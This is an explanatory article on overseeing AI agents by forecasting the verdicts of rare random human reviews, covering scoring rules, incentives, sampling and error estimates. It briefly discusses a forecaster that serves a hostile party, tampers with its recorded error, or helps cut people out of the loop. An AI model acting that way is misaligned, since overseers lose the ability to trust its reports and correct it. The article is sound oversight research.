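# Overseeing AI with forecasts of human reviews that are rarely carried out

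## The basic scheme and where it came from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people examine what an AI system does and approve, correct or stop it. A careful review can take hours, and AI systems now act far faster than that. One proposed solution is to have a model forecast what a careful human review of each action would conclude, and to act on the forecast. People review only a small random sample of actions, and they use the results to train the forecasting model and measure its accuracy.

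Some invented round figures show the size of the problem. A software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, runs commands and changes files on its own, and the agent takes 100,000 actions a day. To review one action, an engineer has to read the code, work out what the action affected and look for hidden faults. This takes five hours and, at $100 an hour, costs $500. Reviewing every action would cost $50 million a day and require 62,500 engineers working eight-hour days. Reviewing 0.1 percent of the actions, or 100 a day, would cost $50,000 a day.

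A less laborious way to cover every action is to have the agent pause while the user takes a quick look and clicks to allow or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little, but Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the clicks with an automatic classifier.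 Even so, the results hardly support relying on clicks. The Claude Code users who approved 97 percent of requests rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so people do push back on larger questions.

Humans are also less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

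Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents two definitions that researchers have given it. The older one is the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. A later one, from 2022, is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

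*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) gives the older definition, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner cares about how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Every day, the robot can learn from something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a robot that learns only from visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true reward on a small fraction of occasions, possibly chosen at random, and training a model to predict the reward on the rest.

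Forecasting reviews is meant for cases where AI systems produce more work than people can review. It assumes that a reviewer with enough time, and perhaps with AI help, would reach a sound verdict. When that assumption is wrong, an accurate forecaster reproduces the reviewer's mistakes. Other methods, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, try to improve the reviewer's verdict.

### One action, step by step

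Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a database table that it believes no program still uses.

1. The agent proposes the deletion. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The forecaster, a separate model, reads the proposal and its context and estimates the probability that a review would approve it, say 0.97.
3. The company's software acts on that number at once. If the company has set a threshold of 0.95, the deletion goes ahead. At 0.60 the software would block it, and the agent would have to find another way or ask a person.
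4. A random draw decides whether the proposal goes to review. Every proposal, blocked or not, has the same chance, the review rate *q*, which is 0.001 here.
5. If the draw picks this one, a reviewer spends hours on it and gives a verdict without having seen the forecast. The verdict may arrive days after the deletion.
6. The verdict scores the forecast, and the case joins the forecaster's training data.

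For the other 999 of every thousand proposals, the process ends with the draw. The forecast determines the outcome, and nobody learns for certain what human reviewers would have concluded.

The forecaster must be unable to predict which cases will be drawn for review. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on the wiki Arbital. Engineers usually collect labelled examples, train a model on them and then deploy it. The model may have learned to rely on an accidental feature of the examples, and the cases it meets may drift away from them over time. Under the random draw, any live case can become a training example, and the draw happens only after the model has produced its output. If the model cannot predict the draw, the reviewed cases cannot differ noticeably from the unreviewed ones, so good behaviour on the reviewed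 cases carries over. Christiano expected this to be more than most purposes require, but he valued it because it would take relatively few resources and still work in extreme cases.

The guarantee applies to forecasts in general, and 100 reviews a day may not include a rare kind of disaster for a long time. It also assumes that the forecaster tries to be accurate. If the forecaster works for payment, the company needs a payment formula under which honest forecasts earn the most.

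### Random review without the forecasts

The company could drop the forecaster and review 100 random actions a day instead. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited items would fail, and that 90 are needed if 5 percent would fail. Their audits involve questioning developers about whether they understand AI-written work, but the arithmetic is the same for any random check. They also expect the prospect of an audit to change how people behave, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But audits will change an AI agent's behavior only if their results are used in its training, or if it takes the prospect of an audit into account when it acts.

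Random review cannot stop a particular bad action. Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 actions are seriously harmful. A random sample of 0.1 percent has about a 2 percent chance of including any of them, and the harm is done by the time the reviewer has finished. A forecaster checks every action beforehand, so if it recognises 15 of the harmful ones, the software blocks those 15. But if it also wrongly flags 1 percent of good actions, the software holds up about a thousand of them a day.

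An obvious compromise is to hold back only irreversible actions and have people review all of them. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that share, the coding agent would generate 800 reviews a day, costing $400,000, and would wait hours for each. A model would still have to sort the irreversible actions from the rest, as Claude did for Anthropic's estimate. The expense may be worthwhile for a company whose worst risks all lie in that 0.8 percent, and the company could still forecast the verdicts on everything else.

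Claude Code's automatic classifier is already in use and resembles the scheme. It judges each action before it runs, and it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Anthropic describes testing and hardening the classifier with simulated attacks and with sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It does not describe picking ordinary actions at random for long human review, which would tie the classifier's judgements to considered human verdicts.

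### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano had described the scheme in *Human in counterfactual loop*, another post on Arbital. He considered machines that trade assets, operate heavy equipment or fight wars. The usual options are to let such a machine run unsupervised, to have it do only what a person tells it, or to let it run while a person watches and can override it. Christiano added a fourth option, in which the machine consults a person with a very small probability and always does what it predicts the person would have said if consulted.

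Each time the system needs feedback, it predicts what feedback a person would give and acts on that prediction. It also randomly selects a small fraction of these cases, perhaps 0.001 percent, for human review. In those cases, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. At this rate, the coding agent would trigger one review a day, at a cost of $500.

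Christiano gave two reasons why the rate of reviews cannot fall to zero. First, overseers need practice, since a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He thought this a weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One overseer could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day, or even a month. Second, the predictor needs data. A sophisticated system could manage with very few direct observations because it can draw on everything else it knows about people. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what the speaker would think of a plan to drop them. A weak system might need to consult the overseer regularly, though many similar systems could share what they learn.

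Christiano argued that this arrangement lets one person oversee many machines without making them wait. Because so few cases reach the overseer, each can get hours of thought or go to a whole group of people, with a "democracy-in-the-loop" as his extreme case. If the predictor is strong, he argued, every failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that human oversight would have let through anyway. A system with a weak predictor makes mistakes that a person would have caught, but these mistakes don't come from having different preferences from the overseer's.

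Christiano also argued that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly at human level. This is the most doubtful step, because the predictor has seconds to anticipate a verdict that takes the reviewer hours of tracing through code. A model as skilled as the reviewer could still miss what only the tracing would reveal. Christiano proposed testing this, at least for decisions that people now make in haste, by recording the circumstances and then comparing how well an AI and a person on the spot predict the outcome of long deliberation.

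A flexible system trying to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities to do so, and Christiano's use of predicted feedback does not fundamentally change that. The predictor is one more part that can fail, though he considered it a minor addition to a long list of such parts.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the idea in machine learning terms and added to the list of open problems. A forecaster that never stops learning can eventually adjust when the agent's work changes, but it may perform very badly in the meantime. An approximate forecast of a human might in effect be a forecast of someone human-like with different values. Training might also produce a model that optimizes for something other than accurate forecasts. Dai also stressed that the forecast must not influence the verdict,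 since a reviewer who sees the forecast first may simply confirm it.

### Hanson's historians and Gooen's rater

The economist Robin Hanson arrived at a similar design by thinking about how to fund science. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed a market in which scientists stake their reputations on disputed questions. Such bets can only be settled if people eventually know and agree on the answer, and for the merit of a research paper, that requires someone to judge it. *How To Fund Prestige Science* (Hanson 2018) therefore proposed paying for the judging. Each paper would have a chance, perhaps a small one, of being randomly selected in, say, 30 years. Historians would then study the selected paper's influence, novelty and soundness and rank it against its contemporaries. Until then, traders would buy and sell assets that pay according to the paper's rank, but only if the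 paper is selected. The market is therefore conditional, and its prices serve as today's best estimate of how the paper deserves to rank.

Hanson wanted journals and employers to consult these prices, so that a journal might publish the submissions with the highest expected rank. To check the historians' verdicts, he proposed that a later generation of historians re-examine a large share of them, perhaps a third, after another 30 years, with the first judges' money and standing at stake. He did not know how well any of this would work, so he suggested hiring separate teams to rank random papers from 30 to 300 years ago, to see how far the rankings vary with the team, the effort and the time elapsed. The same experiment would suit reviews of AI work, because a forecaster cannot predict a verdict that depends mostly on who happens to give it. In a follow-up, *More Academic Prestige Futures*,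 Hanson doubted that patrons of science would do much to help bring in reforms, because they mainly pay for association with impressive people.

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz (2021) has since applied the same approach to compensating people who lose out from new legislation. In his scheme, intermediaries buy millions of claims, and a tribunal carefully adjudicates only about 1,000 of them. The whole compensation fund goes to the holders of those claims, in proportion to the tribunal's valuations. Because any claim might come before the tribunal, buyers have reason to pay more for stronger ones.

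Within days of Hanson's 2018 post, Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting application at the time, published the most general version of the scheme. *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) lists research papers, projects, risk estimates and important actions by AI systems among the things people might evaluate this way. In his worked example, a single trusted rater, Samantha, scores papers from 1 to 10 and cannot keep up. Other people spend a month forecasting her scores for 100 papers, each giving a probability for every possible score. Samantha then rates 10 of the papers, chosen at random. After several rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the forecasters are and how best to combine their forecasts. With enough forecasts on record, engineers could train models to do the forecasting. Reviewing the coding agent at Gooen's 10 percent rate would cost $5 million a day,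 so that rate suits papers better than an agent's individual actions.

Gooen claimed that forecasts extend one good rater's judgement to many more items and, because she now rates so few herself, let her spend 40 hours on a paper instead of four. He also thought forecasters might write up arguments and evidence that help her, though he warned that this could bias her. He considered letting the rater choose the most questionable forecasts to check, which might be more efficient than a random draw, but then forecasters would put their effort into the items they expected her to pick. He returned to the question of how to divide a budget between forecasting and rating in a later note, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, where he suspected that organisers can spend little on rating. He offered only a rough formula for paying forecasters, based on accuracy and quantity, and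 admitted that the incentives could be tricky to work out.

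## How random selection rewards honest forecasts

A company that rewards forecasters for accuracy can accidentally reward exaggeration. Let the verdict *v* be 1 if a review approves an action and 0 if it rejects it, and let *p* be the forecast probability of approval. An obvious score is 1 minus the distance between *v* and *p*. A forecaster that believes the chance of approval is 0.9 then expects to score 0.82 if it reports 0.9, but 0.90 if it reports 1. So it reports 1, which clears the company's threshold of 0.95, and the deletion goes ahead even though an honest forecast would have blocked it.

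Squaring the distance solves this. The quadratic score is

S(p, v) = 1 − (v − p)²

Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of approval is *t*. Its expected score is then

t[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − t)[1 − p²] = 1 − t(1 − t) − (p − t)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *t*. Any other report lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between *p* and *t*. When *t* is 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.91, and reporting 1 gives 0.90.

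A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the quadratic rule to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. They also point out that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, which matters for rare disasters. Suppose reviewers would reject a certain kind of action once in 100 times, and a forecaster predicts once in 1,000. The quadratic rule penalises this error less than 1 percent as much as a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5. The logarithmic rule penalises it about 70 percent as much. This rule is also strictly proper, and its score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave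 to the actual verdict. But its penalty is infinite if that probability was 0, so the company would have to forbid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

### Scoring only the reviewed items

The company learns the verdict on only one action in a thousand. It can pay *B* dollars per unit of score on reviewed actions and nothing on the rest. If the review rate is *q*, the expected payment is *qB* times the expected score. Multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report maximises it, so an honest report still maximises the expected payment when *q* is 0.001. A market can create the same incentive by refunding bets on items that nobody reviews.

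Random selection rewards honest forecasts only if the chance of review does not depend on the forecast. If the company doubles the review rate for forecasts below 0.5, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.6 does better by reporting 0.49. Doing so lowers its expected score in a review from 0.76 to about 0.748, but doubles its chance of being paid.

The draw must also not depend on what the verdict would be. Reviewers might abandon tedious cases that look clean, making a bad action three times as likely as a good one to end in a verdict. If reviewers would approve 97 percent of some kind of deletion if every review were finished, only 91.5 percent of the finished reviews will be approvals, and a forecaster will earn the most by reporting that lower number. The software would then block deletions that it should allow.

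As in Christiano's design, the draw must stay unpredictable until the forecasts are locked. Otherwise a paid forecaster could work hard on the 100 actions drawn for review and guess on the other 99,900.

Even perfectly random selection doesn't ensure honest forecasts if the forecaster cares what the company decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall, when the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The paper proposes an extra payment that cancels out the forecaster's interest in the decision, which requires the mayor to know how large that interest is. With only a rough estimate, the mayor can limit how far the forecaster will misreport but generally can't guarantee an honest forecast. When reviews are rare, even a small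 interest in the decision can outweigh the expected penalty for lying.

### Paying for research

A forecaster can be honest without putting in much effort. If reviews approve 90 percent of table deletions, it can report 0.9 every time without examining any of them. To do better, it would have to search the company's code for programs that still use the table, which takes computing time.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out when such effort pays, using students who grade each other's essays. Teaching assistants check a random few of the grades. A student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant if there is a check, and is a flat amount otherwise. At the lowest check rate that works, careful reading and a quick glance leave the student equally well off. For the forecaster, let *c* be the cost of the research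 and Δ the amount by which it raises the expected score. The research pays only if

qBΔ > c

With *q* = 0.1 percent, Δ = 0.05 and *c* = $0.20, *B* must exceed $4,000.

Under the quadratic rule, Δ is the average squared change in the forecaster's estimate. For example, suppose the forecaster starts at 0.9. In one case out of six, its search finds a warning sign and its estimate drops to 0.4. In the other five, the search clears the deletion completely and the estimate rises to 1. Δ is then 0.05.

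At $4,000 per unit of score, this forecaster earns an average of $3,840 per reviewed action, or $384,000 a day for 100 reviews. That is far more than the $50,000 cost of the reviews or the $20,000 cost of the research it buys. Most of the money is wasted, because forecasting 0.9 without doing the research would already score 0.91.

The company could pay only for improvement over a baseline forecast of 0.9. The rule stays proper because the amount it subtracts depends only on the verdict. The average bill falls to $20,000 a day, but a forecaster that reports 0.4 now owes the company $1,400 if the reviewer approves. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that harsh enough penalties can motivate effort even when checks are rare, but most real applications can't charge people for bad work. A company could perhaps require deposits from the firms that supply its forecasting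 models.

If payments can't be negative, a different scoring rule helps. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that rewards research most when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. The best rule amounts to a choice between two bets, one that the item is safer than the baseline and one that it is riskier. For the deletions, "riskier" could pay $2,160 if the reviewer rejects, and "safer" could pay $240 if the reviewer approves. A forecaster that has done no research expects $216 from either bet, while one that has done the research expects $416. With one review per thousand actions, the extra $200 averages 20 cents per action, which just covers the cost of the research. Payments average about $41,600 a day.

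The drawback is that every forecast above 0.9 earns the same, so the forecaster has no reason to distinguish 0.91 from 0.99, even though the company needs to know whether the number exceeds 0.95. Li and colleagues point out that adding a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this in principle, though the reward for precision is then also small. The designer also has to know the baseline. Li and colleagues show that, without this knowledge, the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best single rule, though it can be far from the best when the baseline is known. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each best under different assumptions about what the forecaster might learn.

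None of these rules pays much for research on actions that look safe. If the forecaster starts at 0.999, even knowing the verdict for certain raises its expected score by only about 0.001, and *B* would have to be around $200,000 to justify spending 20 cents on research. Paid forecasters therefore have the least reason to investigate a disaster that looks routine.

Gao and colleagues found that trying to save money through peer prediction, which for the company would mean paying forecasters for agreeing with each other on the unreviewed actions, makes things worse. Students grading work can agree by judging its length, formatting or grammatical errors, which takes almost no effort, so the checks must be frequent enough to make them give up this easy agreement. Under some assumptions about the rewards, Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay for unchecked work needs no more checks than any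 general-purpose peer-prediction method they knew of. An earlier version of the flat-pay system had worked in a large class over three years.

Xu and colleagues dispute how far the result extends. They cite simulations in which peer prediction responded to effort about as well as random checks on 20 percent of tasks, as long as the workers were already trying reasonably hard. But the payments are supposed to produce much of that effort. Forecasters built on the same model could also easily agree on something superficial, such as the size of a code change.

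### Bigger payments and more luck

If the company reviewed every action, it could motivate the same research with $4 per unit of score. Dividing by *q* turns this into $4,000 on the actions it does review. In general, if a reviewed item pays *S*/*q* and an unreviewed one pays nothing, the expected payment is *q* × E[*S*]/*q* = E[*S*], the same as under full review. The variance, however, becomes

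E[S²]/q − E[S]²

For the forecaster that does its research, this raises the variance from about 0.01 to 930. Its pay averages $3.84 per action, with a standard deviation of about $122. A forecaster that handles 1,000 actions a day has a 37 percent chance of earning nothing on a given day. One that handles all 100,000 earns an average of $384,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about $39,000. Nearly all of that variation comes from day-to-day changes in the number of reviews. If the company always drew exactly 100 actions, the standard deviation would fall to about $4,000.

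Large, rare payments can also discourage honest forecasts, because proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecaster cares only about its average earnings. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who earns 100 times the quadratic score and believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a cautious analyst may prefer it.

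Rare reviews make this worse. An unreviewed action pays nothing whatever the forecaster reported, so only the payments after a review affect the choice of report. Those payments are a thousand times larger than under full review. Someone who would ignore the risk with $4 at stake might well be cautious with $4,000, and forecasts moved towards 0.5 would delay many good actions. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments if the designer knows how averse to risk the forecaster is. They also describe an older solution that doesn't require this knowledge, in which the prize is fixed and chance decides who gets it. The company could offer the same prize after every review and use the score as the probability of winning it.

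More frequent reviews would reduce the role of luck. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two workers who compete for a prize. As the checks cover more of the work, the better worker wins more often, and a smaller prize is enough to make both try.

### Forecasters that are trained rather than paid

In the basic scheme, the forecaster is a model, so it is trained instead of paid. After each review, engineers adjust its parameters to reduce its error, (*v* − *p*)², which is 1 minus the quadratic score. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that this works because minimising the average error on a random sample leads to the true probabilities, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

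Because the company chooses which actions to review at random, the average error on reviewed actions is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all actions. The training adjustments therefore have the same average direction as they would if people reviewed every action. Having fewer reviews makes the adjustments noisier but doesn't bias them. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would only make the training steps larger.

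The effort condition does not apply here either. Engineers decide how much computing time the model gets for each forecast. They could also let the model decide how long to investigate and, during training, subtract a penalty for computing time from its score on the reviewed actions. The model would then learn to investigate when Δ exceeds the penalty, regardless of the review rate.

Incentives matter for a trained model only if it acts strategically, meaning it chooses forecasts for their effect on something other than its accuracy on the current item. Dai's example is a model that expects a hostile party to take control of its training signal one day, and so makes forecasts that serve that party. Dai first argued that supervised training on independently produced verdicts rules out tampering with the score, but later doubted this. The discussion under Dai's post contrasts a model that tries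 to forecast close to the verdict with one that tries to have a low error recorded. The two behave identically until the second has a chance to alter the record, so no number of ordinary reviews would distinguish them.

### Choosing which items to review

If the company chooses actions to review uniformly at random, most reviews will go to routine actions. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 actions touch customer data. A uniform draw of 100 would include about one of them. The company could instead review 50 of those 1,000 and 50 of the other 99,000, as long as it records each action's probability of review, *q*. To estimate how many of the 100,000 actions reviewers would reject, it weights each reviewed action by 1/*q*. A rejected action that touches customer data then counts as 20 rejections, and any other rejected action counts as 1,980.

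*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that known selection probabilities allow an exact correction of this kind, but that the weights add variance. In the example, one more rejection among the ordinary actions raises the estimate by almost 2,000.

Under this arrangement, paid forecasters stay honest even without the weights, because each action's review rate is fixed before anyone makes a forecast. Without the weights, research on customer data pays about 100 times as well as research on anything else, which the company may want. If the review rate depends on the forecast, the weights are needed to keep forecasters honest. With them, the forecaster that shaded its report to 0.49 would double its chance of a review but halve its payment if reviewed, so it would gain nothing. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012)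 gives the general form of this correction for a decision maker who picks one action at random and sees only that action's outcome.

The company has a stronger reason to weight the reviews when it measures or pays a forecaster than when it trains one. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) proved that suitable weights remove the bias if every item has some chance of selection. The weights helped them train simple models, but were sometimes useless or harmful for deep neural networks trained on little data.

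Reviewers could also simply pick whatever looks suspicious, or whichever forecasts they doubt, as Gooen considered. Suppose that colleagues have raised doubts about 100 of 1,000 proposed deletions and that reviewers mostly pick from those:

| Deletions | Proposed | Reviews would reject | Reviewers pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues raised doubts | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| No doubts | 900 | 18 | 5 |

Reviews would approve 94 percent of all deletions, but only about 64 percent of the ones reviewers pick. A forecaster that can't see the colleagues' doubts learns to report 0.64 for everything, so the software blocks nearly every deletion. If it can see them, it learns the right number for the doubtful deletions but gets only five examples of the others. Those others include 18 bad deletions that nobody suspected. If the company pays for forecasts, the same improvement earns 81 times as much on a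 doubtful deletion as on any other.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with this by running two kinds of audit. In the first, it examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that rates other returns for risk. The second kind targets the returns with high ratings, and the IRS keeps those results out of both the estimate and the model's training.

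Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both raise money and estimate total underpayment. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of money but gave substantially biased estimates of the total. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the bias. Their own method gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection, then weighted the results to account for those chances. It removed the bias and raised about as much money, but its estimates were noisier.

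The company could likewise let reviewers choose 80 of the day's 100 actions and draw the other 20 at random from all 100,000. The reviewers' choices would catch more bad actions than random selection would, and the random draws would still provide unbiased scores for the forecasters. But each forecast would then have only a 0.02 percent chance of being scored, so the company would have to raise the payment per unit of score from $4,000 to $20,000 to justify 20 cents of research under the quadratic rule.

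## How many reviews are needed

If the company draws all 100 of its daily reviews at random, it has 500 verdicts after five days. These are plenty for estimating how often reviewers would approve the agent's work and may be a good start on training a forecaster, but they are far too few to show that disasters are rare.

### Measuring the agent and the forecaster

Suppose reviewers approved 450 of the 500 actions. The simplest estimate of the approval rate for all 500,000 actions in those five days is 90 percent. At that rate the verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the 95 percent margin of error is

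1.96 × √(0.09 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. This estimate makes no use of the forecasts. The company could average all 500,000 of them instead, but the forecaster may be too generous or too harsh.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Their method takes the average forecast over all items and corrects it by the average error on the reviewed ones:

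estimate = (mean of *p* over all *N* actions) + (mean of *v* − *p* over the *n* reviewed actions)

Suppose the forecast chance of approval averages 91 percent over all the actions and 92 percent over the 500 that were reviewed. Reviewers approved 90 percent of those 500, so the forecasts were 2 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 91 − 2 = 89 percent. This is lower than the 90 percent from the reviews alone because the sample happened to contain slightly safer actions than usual, which only the forecasts could show.

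The margin now depends mainly on how much the forecaster's errors vary. If *v* − *p* has a variance of 0.02 and the forecasts themselves have a variance of 0.07, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.07 / 500,000 + 0.02 / 500) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. To get the same margin without forecasts, the company would need about 2,240 reviews, which would cost an extra $870,000.

The correction term also measures the forecaster's average error, which here is 2 points, give or take 1.2. Large errors in opposite directions could still average out to near zero, so the company should track the mean squared error too. A forecaster that always reported 0.9 would have a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.02 for this one.

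Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the model is, but they require that it was not trained on the reviews used to measure its errors. A forecaster trained on the 500 verdicts will make unusually small errors on them. When labels are scarce, one remedy is to train on part of the data, test on the rest, and rotate the parts. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that their method for using the same labels to train and to measure consistently gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for training. The problem hardly arises under the basic scheme, because each verdict can test the forecaster before training it.

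### How much the forecasts save

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that forecasts reduce the number of reviews needed by a fraction of about *R*², the share of the variation in verdicts that the forecasts explain. In the example, *R*² is 0.07/0.09, so the company needs about 78 percent fewer reviews.

Poor forecasts can make the estimate less precise. If the forecaster's errors had a variance of 0.12, the margin would be 3.0 points, wider than with no forecasts. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies every forecast by a weight chosen from the data to minimize the margin. If the forecasts are useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is based almost entirely on the reviews.

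Savings in practice have been smaller than in the example. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using each classifier's own confidence as the forecast. With the forecasts, the estimates were as precise as they would have been with about 50 percent more human labels and no forecasts, so about a third fewer labels were needed for the same precision.

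Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. To save 78 percent, the company would need a forecaster that is right about the verdicts more often than the agent is right about its work. That may be possible if judging the work is easier than doing it, but the company shouldn't count on it when the same model does both jobs.

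Even when combining forecasts with human reviews saves only a modest number of reviews, it is much more reliable than trusting the forecasts alone. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems using human and automatic scores. They repeatedly sampled from data that people had already scored in full, so they knew the right answers. When they used only a language model's scores, their 95 percent intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. After they corrected the scores with a small number of human ones, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than with human scores alone. In simulations, they also found that the standard significance test can raise too many false alarms when human labels are few, partly because it estimates the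 weight and the margin from the same few items. For small samples, they offer a test that avoids these approximations but makes stronger assumptions about symmetry in the data.

### Dividing a budget between forecasts and reviews

These methods take the number of reviews as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to choose it when cheap ratings cost money too. If every item has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best chance is

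√[(*c*/*C*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*)]

Here *c* and *C* are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, *V* is the variance of the expensive ratings, and *E* is the mean squared difference between the cheap and expensive ratings. When *E* is nearly as large as *V*, the cheap ratings are worthless, so the whole budget should go on expensive ones.

If a forecast costs $0.20, a review costs $500, *E* = 0.02 and *V* = 0.09, the best review rate is about 1.1 percent. A budget of $50,000 would then cover forecasts for about 9,000 actions and reviews of 96 of them. Forecasting the other 91,000 actions would improve the estimate very little. The company needs those forecasts anyway because its software acts on them, so for the company the formula mostly shows that better measurement requires buying more reviews.

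Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived the best rule for cases where the chance of review can differ between items. The rule sets each item's chance of review in proportion to the typical size of the cheap rater's error on similar items, up to a limit of 100 percent, and weights the results as in the earlier customer-data example.

They tested both rules by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The expensive rating was a majority vote over ten runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a much smaller model trained to predict that vote. They set the review rates using data from comparisons of other models. To bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points, the rule with varying chances needed about 40 percent of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. On only the easiest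 and hardest questions, it needed about 50 percent.

When the team instead had to learn the rates from 200 fully rated examples, the improvement was smaller but still consistent. In a test with human verdicts on whether answers were correct and supported by a document, varying the rate did little better than keeping it fixed, because the cheap rater was not good enough at identifying which of its own ratings were wrong. A version given the true errors often did much better. For reviews of an agent's work, this favours starting with a fixed rate. The 40 percent figure may also overstate the method's benefit, since it is probably easier for a small model to imitate another model than a panel of engineers.

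### Rare failures

Now suppose that none of the 500 reviews turned up a serious failure. If serious failures occur at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random reviews is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The highest rate that 500 clean reviews leave plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rn* = 3 and

*r* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 500 the limit is 0.6 percent, so after five days with no bad verdicts, the agent could still have taken up to 3,000 seriously harmful actions out of 500,000.

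In the earlier example, 20 of each day's 100,000 actions were seriously harmful, a rate of 0.02 percent. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the company would need 15,000 random reviews that find no serious harm. At 100 reviews a day, this would take 150 days and cost $7.5 million. If the rate is 0.02 percent, those daily reviews will find a seriously harmful action about once every 50 days, and the agent will propose about 1,000 such actions in that time.

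Forecasts hardly improve this measurement. The forecaster in that example flagged 15 of the 20 harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues give a formula for *R*² when both verdict and forecast are yes or no, and for this forecaster *R*² is about 0.011. Its forecasts would let the software block three quarters of the harmful actions but reduce the number of reviews needed by only about 1 percent, because most of the actions it flags are harmless. The company could learn a lot about the 15 by reviewing flagged actions at a higher rate, but the five that the forecaster missed are scattered among 99,000 actions it did not flag.

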